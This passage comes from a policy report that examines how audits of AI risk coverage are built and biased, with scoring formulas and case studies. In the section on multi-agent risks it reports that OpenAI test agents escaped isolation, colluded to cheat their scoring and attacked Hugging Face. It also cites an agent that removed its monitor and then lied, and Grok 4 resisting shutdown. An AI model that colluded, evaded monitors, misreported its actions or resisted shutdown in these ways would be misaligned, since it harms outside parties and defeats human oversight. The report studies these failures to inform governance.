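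The MIT mitigation catalog includes several measures to reduce this harm, so a lack of proposed solutions clearly doesn't justify giving it low priority. It also isn't too early to act, because data centers already use large amounts of energy.

The remaining excuses are more plausible. Energy and environmental regulators may be better placed to act than the bodies that write AI policy, and general pollution law already covers part of the problem. The analyst therefore can't conclude from the low count that the risk is neglected without checking whether those regulators are dealing with the growth in demand from AI. If they are, the gap mostly results from looking only at AI documents.

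The analyst can't complete the tests for AI welfare because the severity of the risk is unknown. No federal document mentions AI welfare, but the survey's scale had no category for harm to AI systems, and experts interpreted the question differently. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main figures and warn against reading the low scores as a judgment that AI welfare is unimportant. The analyst should therefore record the need as unknown rather than low.

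### Combining vulnerability and coverage in one score

Hung and colleagues used the survey's sector ratings to look for sectors that get less attention than their vulnerability suggests. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey's website, defines vulnerability as a combination of exposure to AI and sensitivity to harm.

Their simpler score, called *attention divergence*, compares a sector's vulnerability to a risk with the share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector. The ratings run from 1 to 5, so the formula first converts them to a scale from 0 to 1:

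attention divergence = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − sector's share of documents on the risk

The second score, *integrated governance divergence*, also takes depth into account. Depth here is the proportion of the documents mentioning both the sector and the risk that give good coverage. The formula replaces the share with the geometric mean of share and adjusted depth, which is the square root of their product:

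adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth

integrated divergence = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − √(share × adjusted depth)

The 0.1 gives brief mentions some weight. Without it, a sector with brief mentions but no good coverage would get the same score as one that no document mentions.

Suppose experts rate a sector 5 for fraud, 20% of the documents on fraud mention the sector, and 40% of those cover it well. The rating converts to 1, so attention divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.46. The square root of 0.20 × 0.46 is about 0.30, so integrated divergence is about 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The rating of 5 and the 20% share match the published figures for finance and fraud, if the audit's labels are right. The 40% is invented but close to the 38.7% for finance overall.

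The integrated score is lower in this example because the geometric mean of 20% and 46% is higher than 20%. With a share of 20%, any depth above about 11% makes the gap look smaller than mentions alone would. Although the integrated score is the stricter measure, it often shows smaller gaps for sectors that few documents mention.

Hung and colleagues give each sector one score by squaring its 24 differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring gives large differences more weight. A sector with a difference of 0.4 on every risk scores 0.40, while a sector with 0.8 on half of the risks and 0 on the rest scores 0.57, although the average difference is 0.4 in both.

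### What the divergence scores can and can't detect

The scores compare sectors, so they can't be used to identify neglected risks. Finance's share is 20% whether 32 of 160 documents on fraud mention it or only 2 of 10 do. Attention divergence is also the same, even though fraud gets far less attention in the second case. An analyst looking for neglected risks should instead compare each risk's severity with its breadth and depth, as with power centralization above.

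The scoring method makes most of the differences positive, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge. Experts rated most sectors at 3 or higher on most risks, and a 3 converts to 0.5, so a sector rated 3 shows a gap unless at least half of the documents on that risk mention it. If all 14 sectors were rated 3, the average document would have to mention seven of them to leave no gap. The average document in the federal corpus mentions 3.9. Even if legislators covered every sector sensibly, with a separate law for each, most of the differences would still be positive.

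A vulnerability rating and a share of documents also have no common unit, so the size of the difference between them has no clear meaning. Suppose sector A has a rating of 5 and a share of 50%, and sector B has a rating of 3 and a share of 5%. If a 5 is converted to 1 and a 3 to 0.5, the gaps are 0.50 and 0.45, so A's is larger. But the survey doesn't establish that "moderately vulnerable" is exactly halfway between "not at all" and "extremely." If the analyst converted a 3 to 0.6, B's gap would be 0.55 and the order would reverse. Hung and colleagues recommend using the scores only to rank sectors, but even the ranking can depend on the conversion.

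Squaring also removes the minus signs. A sector with a rating of 3 and a share of 70% has a difference of −0.2, so it gets more attention than its rating suggests. After squaring, this adds as much to the sector's score as a shortfall of 0.2. The combined score therefore measures mismatch in either direction. Reporting shortfalls and surpluses separately would be clearer.

AI welfare causes another problem because no document mentions it. Each sector's share is therefore zero divided by zero, which the study treats as zero, so the whole vulnerability rating counts as a gap. Hung and colleagues warn that this raises all the sector scores. That is generally true compared with counting the difference as zero, but most sectors rate AI welfare between 1 and 3, so including the row can lower a sector's score compared with leaving it out. For example, a sector that scores 0.70 on the other 23 risks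 drops to 0.69 when a rating of 2 for AI welfare is included. Leaving the row out is the better choice, since the experts didn't interpret the question consistently.

Hung and colleagues tested whether such choices affect their results. When they left out AI welfare, finance still had the largest gap on attention divergence, and only two neighboring sectors changed places. Changing the 0.1 in the depth formula to 0.05 swapped health care and national security on the integrated score. The result for finance is fairly stable within this method, but health care's place in the top two depends on a somewhat arbitrary number. Neither test measures the effect of the archive's omission of general law.

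### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

The tests are easier to apply when an institution announces that it is lowering a risk's priority. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics highlighted the removal.

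OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. This amounts to claiming that another part of the company is better placed to deal with the risk.

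The same update introduced five criteria for tracking a risk. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement which of them persuasion fails, but it defines each one in the framework, so outsiders can try to apply them. The last column is a rough assessment.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Probably, for example by inciting mass violence |
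| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Partly, since a change in beliefs is easier to measure than its effect on society |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Uncertain |
| Net new | Harm that people couldn't cause at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Depends on how much AI adds to existing propaganda |
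| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately or can't feasibly repair | Often not, since distrust can build slowly |

Difficulty measuring persuasion probably doesn't explain on its own why OpenAI removed it. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its research categories, which include capabilities it can't yet measure rigorously, but it didn't. This suggests that OpenAI either doubted persuasion could cause harm on that scale or thought its other policies were a better way to deal with it.

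The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable could also exclude other risks in the catalog. Job losses and the concentration of power could do enormous damage over a decade and still not meet the requirement if governments could, in principle, reverse them. The requirement makes sense in a framework for deciding when to hold back a model, because a company has less need to prevent harm that it can fix later. But a risk that doesn't meet it may still deserve high priority elsewhere.

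The expert survey is only indirect evidence of how serious persuasion is. Its highest-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, includes weapons development and self-replication as well as persuasion and manipulation, so the 21.5% chance of catastrophe can't be assigned to persuasion alone. When all the experts chose their main concerns, 22.1% picked disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, the third most common choice. This makes the risk hard to dismiss as minor, but it doesn't show that persuasion meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

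The measures OpenAI named as substitutes for tracking mainly address how its models behave and how people use them after release. None of those in the announcement sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would delay a model, and its May 2026 framework has no published threshold for manipulation either. The removal wasn't simple neglect, since OpenAI named other measures, but they don't replace a threshold for holding back a model.

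Experiments that compare AI with skilled human persuaders can help show whether the risk is measurable and new, but they can't establish on their own that persuasion would cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI could make its decision easier to check by stating what evidence would lead it to track persuasion again. It has done something similar for a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, where the framework lists converting it to a tracked category as a potential response.

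## Which risks several gap analyses find under-covered

If several audits report the same gap, it is less likely to be the result of one coder's mistakes or one archive's omissions. But this is true only if the audits assessed the same risk and were independent of each other, so an analyst has to check both conditions before combining the results.

### Combining the audits

The analyst first translates every audit's categories into one list. The MIT subdomains are a sensible choice because several audits already use them. Some categories are easy to translate, such as Li and colleagues' "misaligned goals" and "loss of human control," which both fit the MIT subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals. Broad categories are harder. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* gives economic and systemic risks an average of 0.30 out of 3, the lowest of its eight domains. That average combines several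 risks, so it doesn't show that each one scores low.

The analyst then marks every category that an audit didn't cover. AI agents didn't fit any of the 29 categories in the same post, so the post has no score for multi-agent risks. Entering a zero would wrongly imply that someone had checked for coverage of these risks and found none.

Finally, the analyst counts only independent findings. The October 2025 pilot, the 2026 dashboard and the September 2026 federal study all use the AGORA archive, the MIT catalog and Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding, so their matching results count as little more than one finding. If each of three audits has a 20% chance of wrongly reporting that a risk gets little attention, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8% (0.2³) when their errors are independent, but 20% when one shared mistake causes all three errors.

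The MIT team changed its prompt and scoring scale after the pilot. According to CSET, transparency was among the three most covered subdomains in the pilot, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative now lists robustness and privacy ahead of it. The three least covered subdomains stayed the same, so their low counts probably don't depend on the exact prompt, though they could still depend on the model or the archive.

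For laws and policies, this leaves two largely independent sets of scores, one from the MIT project and one from *Most AI governance doesn't govern*.

### The combined results

In this table, "low" means a risk ranks near the bottom of the relevant audit or is absent from it. "Adequate" means it gets at least as much attention as most other risks in that audit, which may still be too little. "Not examined" means none of the audits described so far checked for it.

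| Risk | AI laws and policies | Agencies | Developers' frameworks | Tests | Grants and research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | Low | Not examined | Low | Adequate | Low |
| Concentration of power | Low | Not examined | Low | Not examined | Not examined |
| Devaluation of human work | Low | Not examined | Low | Not examined | Not examined |
| Environmental harm | Low | Not examined | Low | Low | Not examined |
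| AI welfare | Low | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Low |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Low | Low | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |

The column for laws is low in every row because these risks were chosen for their low counts in AI documents. The agencies column is nearly empty because the studies of agencies examined other harms, such as unfair shift schedules. Its only assessment comes from the Australian survey, in which most experts considered government measures against unauthorized actions by AI agents inadequate.

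### Multi-agent risks

U.S. federal documents and developers' frameworks rarely or never address harms from interactions between AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar weakness in the EU AI Act, based on legal analysis rather than a count of documents. The act assigns duties by role, such as providing a model or deploying a system. But overseeing interacting agents requires information about the whole network, which no single company has. Outside firms also make many of the tools that agents use, and the act doesn't treat those firms as model providers or system deployers.

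This suggests that the risk is under-covered because most rules and tests deal with one model or one company at a time, more than because it is new. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that tests of a model in isolation can't assess collusion, conflict or failed coordination. In support of this, Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent, but 83.7% of the time against a group of agents with a central coordinator.

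Multi-agent risks have more benchmarks than any other category in Li and colleagues' review, so the audits conflict on whether these risks get little attention. But the benchmarks are not very realistic. All nine run in sandboxes (closed test environments) and give agents only a limited set of tools, and none tests how groups of agents coordinate over long periods in real use. Only two had passed peer review by early 2026.

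Organizations got more guidance in 2026. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), published in August, covers failures that arise when two or more agents interact, but it doesn't directly analyze cases where consumers control all the agents. In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two U.S. security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly advanced AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which "one or more" agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls.

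Agents acting as a group would meet that definition, but a strict coder might still record no coverage of multi-agent risks because the definition doesn't address how interaction between agents creates the danger. Either way, the practices came out too late for the federal study to include them.

The gap in laws and developers' frameworks looks real. Hung and colleagues report that experts agree several sectors are highly vulnerable to these risks. No older body of law clearly covers them, apart from competition law on price-fixing.

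### The July 2026 incident as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

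Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scoring. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Together, the agents achieved things they couldn't have alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, an agent had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

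METR's account is limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI, delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable," and used data that lacked a small share of the relevant communication. These problems could affect the exact numbers but are unlikely to change the conclusion that the agents coordinated.

The timing fits the idea that low coverage precedes harm. The federal corpus, which ends in January 2026, contains nine mentions of multi-agent risks, and none of the 12 company frameworks METR compared in December 2025 listed them. Analysts identified the gap in the October 2025 pilot, before the incident, so they did not choose the category to match it.

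But the incident fits well-covered risks just as well, so an analyst could also use it to argue that high coverage precedes harm. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown software vulnerability, which belongs under AI system security, the subdomain with the most mentions in federal documents. They then carried out a cyberattack, a risk for which OpenAI's framework had already set thresholds and promised safeguards.

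It's also unclear whether more documents on multi-agent risks would have helped. OpenAI later tested an improved monitoring system on a simulation of the incident. It said the system could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. If so, better monitoring could have stopped the attack without any rule about groups of agents. But this is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company knew what it was looking for when it ran the test.

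The sequence of events also does not establish why the agents behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for investigations that would examine, for example, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior.

The incident is stronger evidence of a missing test. Li and colleagues describe the agents in all nine multi-agent benchmarks as already working or communicating with one another, and their descriptions include no test of whether isolated agents can make contact. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now has teams of its strongest models try to make contact in this way. OpenAI may have run a similar test privately before July, but if so, the test didn't reveal the problem or nobody fixed it.

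For a gap analysis, the incident mostly rules out two excuses for giving multi-agent risks low priority: that harmful coordination is only hypothetical, and that it is too early to act. One incident can't show that rarely mentioned risks lead to harm more often than others. To test that, researchers would need to sort a large sample of incidents into all 24 subdomains and compare the results with earlier coverage, accounting for how common and severe each risk already was.

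### Concentration of power

Federal AI documents seldom mention the concentration of power, and none of the 12 developers' frameworks lists it. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* says that no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration, which is a plausible reason for the companies' omission. The post's "Governance & Institutional" domain, which includes concentration among AI labs, has the second-highest average score, 0.85. But the domain also includes other problems, such as regulatory capture, so the average doesn't show how well the instruments cover concentration.

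U.S. antitrust law restricts harmful mergers and unfair ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, but it doesn't prohibit a company from becoming dominant because it has the best product. An AI developer might gain an unusual amount of power that way, so competition law may not fully deal with this risk, though governments could argue that it does.

The gap therefore looks real for companies that gain power lawfully, and experts rated this risk among the most severe. Before calling unfair business practices a gap, an analyst would have to check what competition authorities are doing about them. Protections against a government using AI to entrench itself are in constitutional and election law, which these audits didn't examine either.

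### Devaluation of human work

This MIT subdomain covers AI that reproduces human creative or intellectual work and so devalues it. Only 16 federal documents mention it, and none covers it in substance. The count is low partly because inequality and declining job quality have their own subdomain, which 36 documents mention. But the two together appear in at most 52 documents, or 7.6% of the corpus.

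The low score for economic risks in *Most AI governance doesn't govern* is consistent with this. The post argues that institutions favor risks they can address with existing tools, such as safety evaluations and disclosure rules. Dealing with job losses would require labor ministries, schools and social programs to work together. This is a convincing explanation for why a single AI bill seldom covers jobs in detail.

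The low coverage in AI documents is well established, but whether it amounts to neglect is uncertain. Copyright, employment and unemployment insurance laws can help people whose work AI replaces, and some foundations fund work on this problem, including through the Humanity AI fund. A gap seems most likely for the cultural part of the subdomain, such as declining appreciation of human skill, because no regulator is clearly responsible for it. It's hard to say what a regulator could do about it.

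### Environmental harm

AI laws, developers' frameworks and developers' test reports all give environmental harm little attention. None of the audits examined energy or planning law, where most of the relevant rules are, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems.

In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires permits for large sources of air pollution, including gas turbines that power a data center. State utility commissions help decide how data centers get electricity and who pays for new power lines, and local governments decide where companies can build.

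The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires most data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance. The EU AI Act has a narrower requirement that many developers of general-purpose models document a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

So governments do address AI's environmental harm, but a smaller gap remains in the United States, because turbine permits don't show how much energy a particular model used and developers seldom report it. General protections can also get weaker. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up environmental permits for large data centers, so an analyst should check how agencies apply the older laws as well as whether those laws exist. Better disclosure is the clearest need, and the case for new pollution rules depends on what that check finds.

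### AI welfare

AI welfare gets little attention. No federal document mentions it, and a survey of leading machine learning conferences found only two papers on it. This is probably because people disagree about whether AI systems can be harmed at all, so legislators have no accepted harm to prevent.

In an early version of its dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative put AI welfare among "human centered risks" and suggested that legislators preferred to focus on model safety. In the current version, it describes AI welfare as an emerging consideration and suggests that policy debates on such topics are less mature. Both explanations for the low coverage are guesses based on similar counts, but the current one is more plausible. Because the severity of the problem is unknown, this report classifies AI welfare as receiving low attention rather than as neglected.

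### Misalignment and loss of control

The audits' findings conflict most clearly on misalignment. It appears in only 38 of 684 federal documents, yet most of the large developers have at least one threshold related to loss of control. The Alignment Project has also funded 60 research projects. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* gives "Alignment & Control" an average score of 1.04 out of 3, the highest of its eight domains.

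Company policies explain some of this. In that post, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks each score 2.3 in the domain, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. Without those two frameworks, the average for the remaining 19 instruments would be:

(21 × 1.04 − 2 × 2.3) ÷ 19 ≈ 0.91

Alignment and control would still have the highest average, so the two frameworks can't be the whole explanation. The post also uses a broader category than MIT does. Its author associates alignment with measures such as safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A law that requires such tests could score well in the post but get no credit from the MIT project if it doesn't address the risk itself. The two audits' results agree on a narrower problem, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other goals. Monitoring for it is one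 of the post's 11 nearly empty categories.

Li and colleagues count six benchmarks mainly about loss of control, all from 2025 or 2026 and all run in sandboxes. Only three directly test what a model tends to do, rather than inferring it from results. In one of the six, xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of trials, which is a good reason to test under more realistic conditions.

Governments have started to address loss of control more directly. California's SB 53 includes a model that evades its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that large developers must manage. The federal practices from October 2026 recommend that operators test their control measures before relying on them. In September, two senators introduced a bill that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours any security incident that poses an acute risk to national security, according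 to The Vanguard USA. But the federal practices are voluntary and the bill is not law. Researchers and developers already work on misalignment, so the real gap seems to be the lack of binding federal rules.

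## Who commissions gap analyses and how their aims shape the results

Most gap analyses come from universities, nonprofits and companies that already work on AI risks. Their expertise is useful, but the people who choose the list often have a view about which risks matter. Some of them also gain funding or customers if the analysis finds gaps.

### Who does the work and who pays

The MIT project is based at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies progress in computing, and works closely with the University of Queensland, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page. It built the governance map with CSET. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave CSET $55 million when the center opened in 2019. In 2022, it gave MIT about $13 million for research on trends in AI and computing led by Neil Thompson, FutureTech's director. Both grants predate the map, so they don't show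 who paid for it. In 2025, an online form for the AI Risk Repository invited further "funding partnerships."

Three of the federal study's eight authors took part through Mentorship for Alignment Research Students (MARS), a training program of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. A fourth is from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs AI safety fellowships. Hung and colleagues thank six people for feedback, all of whom are listed as collaborators on either the *About Us* page or the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Team* list. These six know the data well but are less likely than outsiders to question the basic approach.

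The study of social impact reporting comes from the Evaluating Evaluations (EvalEval) Coalition, a research network. Reuel and colleagues disclose that some members, including coauthors, contributed to models or evaluations in the study. They applied the same procedure to all of them, regardless of who had worked on them. One of the paper's advisors is partly funded by several sources, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, whose models are in the study.

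The benchmark audit by Prandi and colleagues has six authors, four of whom list DEXAI as an affiliation. LUCIA, a research project that has DEXAI as its ethics partner, says in its profile *DEXAI* that the company develops ethical evaluation models for clients and institutions.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI and also publishes grades for AI companies. In 2023, it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its largest known gift came in 2021, when Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin donated cryptocurrency then worth more than $600 million. Kobie names the institute among the partners that created the MIT catalog. An outside panel assigns the grades in the institute's AI Safety Index, but the institute chooses the indicators.

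Congress funds the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), and most GAO audits respond to a committee's request or a legal requirement. Its AI audits mostly check whether agencies meet existing duties and follow existing guidance, which makes them hard to dismiss as advocacy. But they are unlikely to cover a risk that Congress has never asked any agency to handle.

Companies that sell compliance tools also use this research. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, based its framework of more than 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls partly on the MIT catalog. A long list of risks helps to sell such software because customers need more help managing it. However, MIT had already published the catalog for anyone to use, so this isn't evidence that Credo AI influenced it. One coauthor of the governance map is also developing a startup that will turn AI policy into practical tools.

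### Documented ties and suspected effects

A financial or professional tie shows that someone had a reason to prefer a result, but not that the tie changed the result. Readers can sometimes use the published numbers to partly check whether it did.

| Audit | Documented tie | Possible suspicion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung and colleagues | Three authors joined through an AI safety program | The study favors risks that the safety field cares about | The abstract highlights socioeconomic, environmental and multi-agent risks, but not misalignment |
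| Reuel and colleagues | Some coalition members worked on models in the study | They scored their own models generously | Hugging Face, where three authors work, averages 0.43 out of 3, while Google has the highest average, 1.30 |
| Prandi and colleagues | Four authors list an evaluation company | They exaggerate the need for new tests | The zero counts are believable, but some claims about the whole field go beyond six benchmarks |
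| Expert survey by Saeri and colleagues | An Australian bank paid for it and reviewed the design | The bank influenced the ratings for finance | The researchers report no such influence, and it's unclear which result a bank would want |

The scores allow only a partial check for favoritism by Reuel and colleagues. EleutherAI, where two authors work, averages 0.61, close to the middle of the 16 developers compared. BigScience, a research project that Hugging Face coordinated, has the fourth-highest average, 0.86. These averages show no clear favoritism, though a few generous decisions would be hard to see in them.

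### Four places where aims can enter

Suppose an environmental group and a data center company each pay for an audit of how the U.S. government handles AI risks. Both could make defensible choices and still get very different results for environmental harm.

| Choice | Environmental group | Data center company |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A list with a row for environmental harm | A broad list, or one without that row, such as the EU Code's four named risks |
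| Corpus | AI documents only | AI documents plus pollution and energy law |
| Threshold | Good coverage, which 2 of the 684 federal documents provide | Any mention, which 38 of them contain |
| Headline | "Only two federal AI documents deal with AI's environmental harm in substance" | "Dozens of federal AI documents mention AI's environmental harm" |

Both headlines would be accurate. If the company used a list that left out the subject, it wouldn't have to report on it at all. Neither sponsor would need to tell the researchers what to find, since each could fund a team whose usual methods suit its aims.

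The list of risks can reflect a team's interests even without a sponsor. Reuel and colleagues took their seven impacts from a 2023 taxonomy whose authors include at least two of their advisors, Irene Solaiman and Zeerak Talat. They considered several alternatives but found them too detailed, too general or limited to how models behave. The 2023 taxonomy also covers effects on society, such as inequality and the concentration of authority, but they left those out because they depend on how people use a model. That is reasonable for a study of developers' reports, but it means that even an audit of social impacts doesn't cover the concentration of power.

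The choice of average can change a headline too. In the benchmark audit, questions about a model's tendency to use its abilities harmfully make up 0.95% of the total. If each of the six benchmarks counts equally, their share is 12.35%. Almost all of the second figure comes from one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, where the language model gave 1,852 of 2,500 questions this label:

(1,852 ÷ 2,500) ÷ 6 ≈ 12.3%

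Prandi and colleagues publish both figures. Someone who wanted to show that tests neglect harmful behavior would quote the first, and a developer defending its tests would quote the second. The first is probably closer to the truth, because it's hard to believe that three-quarters of an academic exam tests whether a model tends to cause harm.

### Two evaluation audits that found different gaps

Reuel and colleagues examined coverage of social impacts and found that developers neglect them. Prandi and colleagues were more concerned with loss of control, and found that benchmarks give little coverage to the capabilities that could lead to it. Both findings can be true, though readers who see AI ethics and AI safety as rivals for attention might think they conflict.

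| | Reuel and colleagues | Prandi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Developers' reports and outside evaluations | Questions from six public benchmarks |
| Bias | Developers average 0.57 out of 3 in 2025 | 56,249 questions |
| Environmental cost | Developers average 0.23 out of 3 in 2025 | Not on the list |
| Evading human oversight | Not on the list | 0 questions |

Both findings can be right because the audits measure different things. A developer that writes one vague sentence about bias and never tests whether its model can evade oversight would fit both. Neither audit could have found the other's main gap. Reuel and colleagues' scores would be the same whether developers described tests of evading oversight in detail or never ran any, and the benchmark audit's results would be the same if every developer published its electricity use.

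Both audits also leave out the tests by METR and Apollo Research, so a reader who combined the two papers could wrongly conclude that hardly anyone tests for dangerous capabilities.

Prandi and colleagues argue that the dominance of questions about hallucination, bias and unreliability "crowds out" the evaluation of other risks, but their counts can't establish this. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, the general knowledge exam, so removing them wouldn't free anyone to write a test for self-replication. To show crowding out, researchers would need evidence about budgets or staff time, such as a team that dropped one test to pay for another.

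Both papers also recommend more of the work their authors do. Reuel and colleagues want sustained funding for outside evaluators, and Prandi and colleagues want developers to invest in internal evaluations and researchers to build new benchmarks. This is a reason to check their arguments carefully but not to reject them, since people often study a problem because they already think it's serious.

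### Three readings of one dataset

Aims and assumptions can also affect how researchers explain a result. The MIT project has published two versions of its governance dashboard. Both list the same five most-covered and five least-covered risks, but they give different explanations for the pattern.

In the earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative suggested that legislators preferred model safety to "human centered risks." It added that the subject was new and that the low counts might reflect a general lack of attention to those risks. In the current version, it suggests that the pattern may reflect how mature each topic is in policy debates, whether technical or legal frameworks exist for it, and how well it fits established regulation.

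The earlier explanation attributes a preference to legislators, which document counts can't show. It also depends on how risks are labeled. Privacy is among the five most-covered risks, and a leak of someone's medical records harms a person. If privacy counts as a human-centered risk, the contrast with model safety is much weaker. The current explanation is also untested, but researchers could check whether coverage of a risk rises after a technical standard or legal framework for it appears.

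Hung and colleagues are even more cautious, warning that low coverage doesn't necessarily mean inadequate governance. But they later write that some sectors aren't getting regulatory attention "commensurate with their rated vulnerability," and they raise the possibility of "symbolic governance," in which documents acknowledge risks but set no enforceable terms. Readers could come away with opposite impressions depending on which passage a journalist quoted.

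The project hasn't explained in either dashboard why its interpretation changed. It's possible that a funder influenced the change, but neither version contains evidence of it. Researchers often become more careful as they learn the limits of their data, which is a simpler explanation.

### Evidence from other fields

Other fields have better evidence on whether sponsors affect conclusions. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The comparison is useful because people who write reviews, like those who write gap analyses, decide which documents to include and how to summarize them.

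Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined studies that compared industry-funded research on drugs and medical devices with other research. The industry-funded studies were about 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. Some of the gap may exist because companies fund research on products that are more likely to work, rather than because of bias.

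AI gap analyses are too few and too varied for a similar comparison. The direction of any bias would also be harder to predict. A tobacco company benefits from a finding that smoking is safe, but many people who fund or carry out gap analyses benefit from finding a problem. A safety funder can use a gap to justify its grants, an evaluation company can sell a test for it, and a researcher can probably publish it more easily than a finding that coverage is adequate. AI developers and government agencies usually benefit when no gap is found.

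### Ways to limit the influence

One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their methods and main measure before they see the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart disease trials funded by the U.S. government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 after 2000, when researchers had to register such trials in advance. Other changes during that period could explain part of the drop. The trials had public funding, so the results also suggest that researchers can favor positive findings without a company paying them to.

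A gap analyst could register the catalog, the corpus, the coverage threshold and the headline measure, ideally before anyone has coded the documents. The MIT team had already published its least-covered risks in October 2025, so Hung and colleagues couldn't have predicted them blind, but they could still have registered the formula for comparing sectors.

When the data behind an analysis is open, critics can redo the analysis with their own choices. The MIT project publishes most of its work under an open license, and Reuel and colleagues have released their scores. A skeptic could leave out every Hugging Face, BigScience and EleutherAI model and check whether the developers' averages change. But the data doesn't cover risks that the researchers never listed.

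Mixed teams can limit how much their members' aims shape the results. The EvalEval paper has authors from universities, companies and nonprofits, but they all worked on a study of social impacts. Including people who expect different results would be more useful. A researcher who works on bias and one who works on loss of control could agree on the list of risks, the corpus and the threshold before either sees a count. They would probably still disagree about which gap matters more, but neither could blame the counts on the other's method.

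### Questions to ask about a gap analysis

- Who paid for the audit, and who would gain money, customers or influence if it found a gap, or if it found none?
- Who chose the list of risks, and did the same people write it?
- Which tests, laws or grants did the analysts leave out, and would they fill any of the reported gaps?
- Does the main finding change if a brief mention counts as coverage, or if it doesn't?
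- Did the analysts choose their main measure before they saw the results?
- Has anyone outside the project checked the coding, and can a critic download the data and recount?
- Do the authors explain the pattern with evidence, or do they guess at what legislators or companies wanted?
- What result would have led the authors to report that a risk was well covered?
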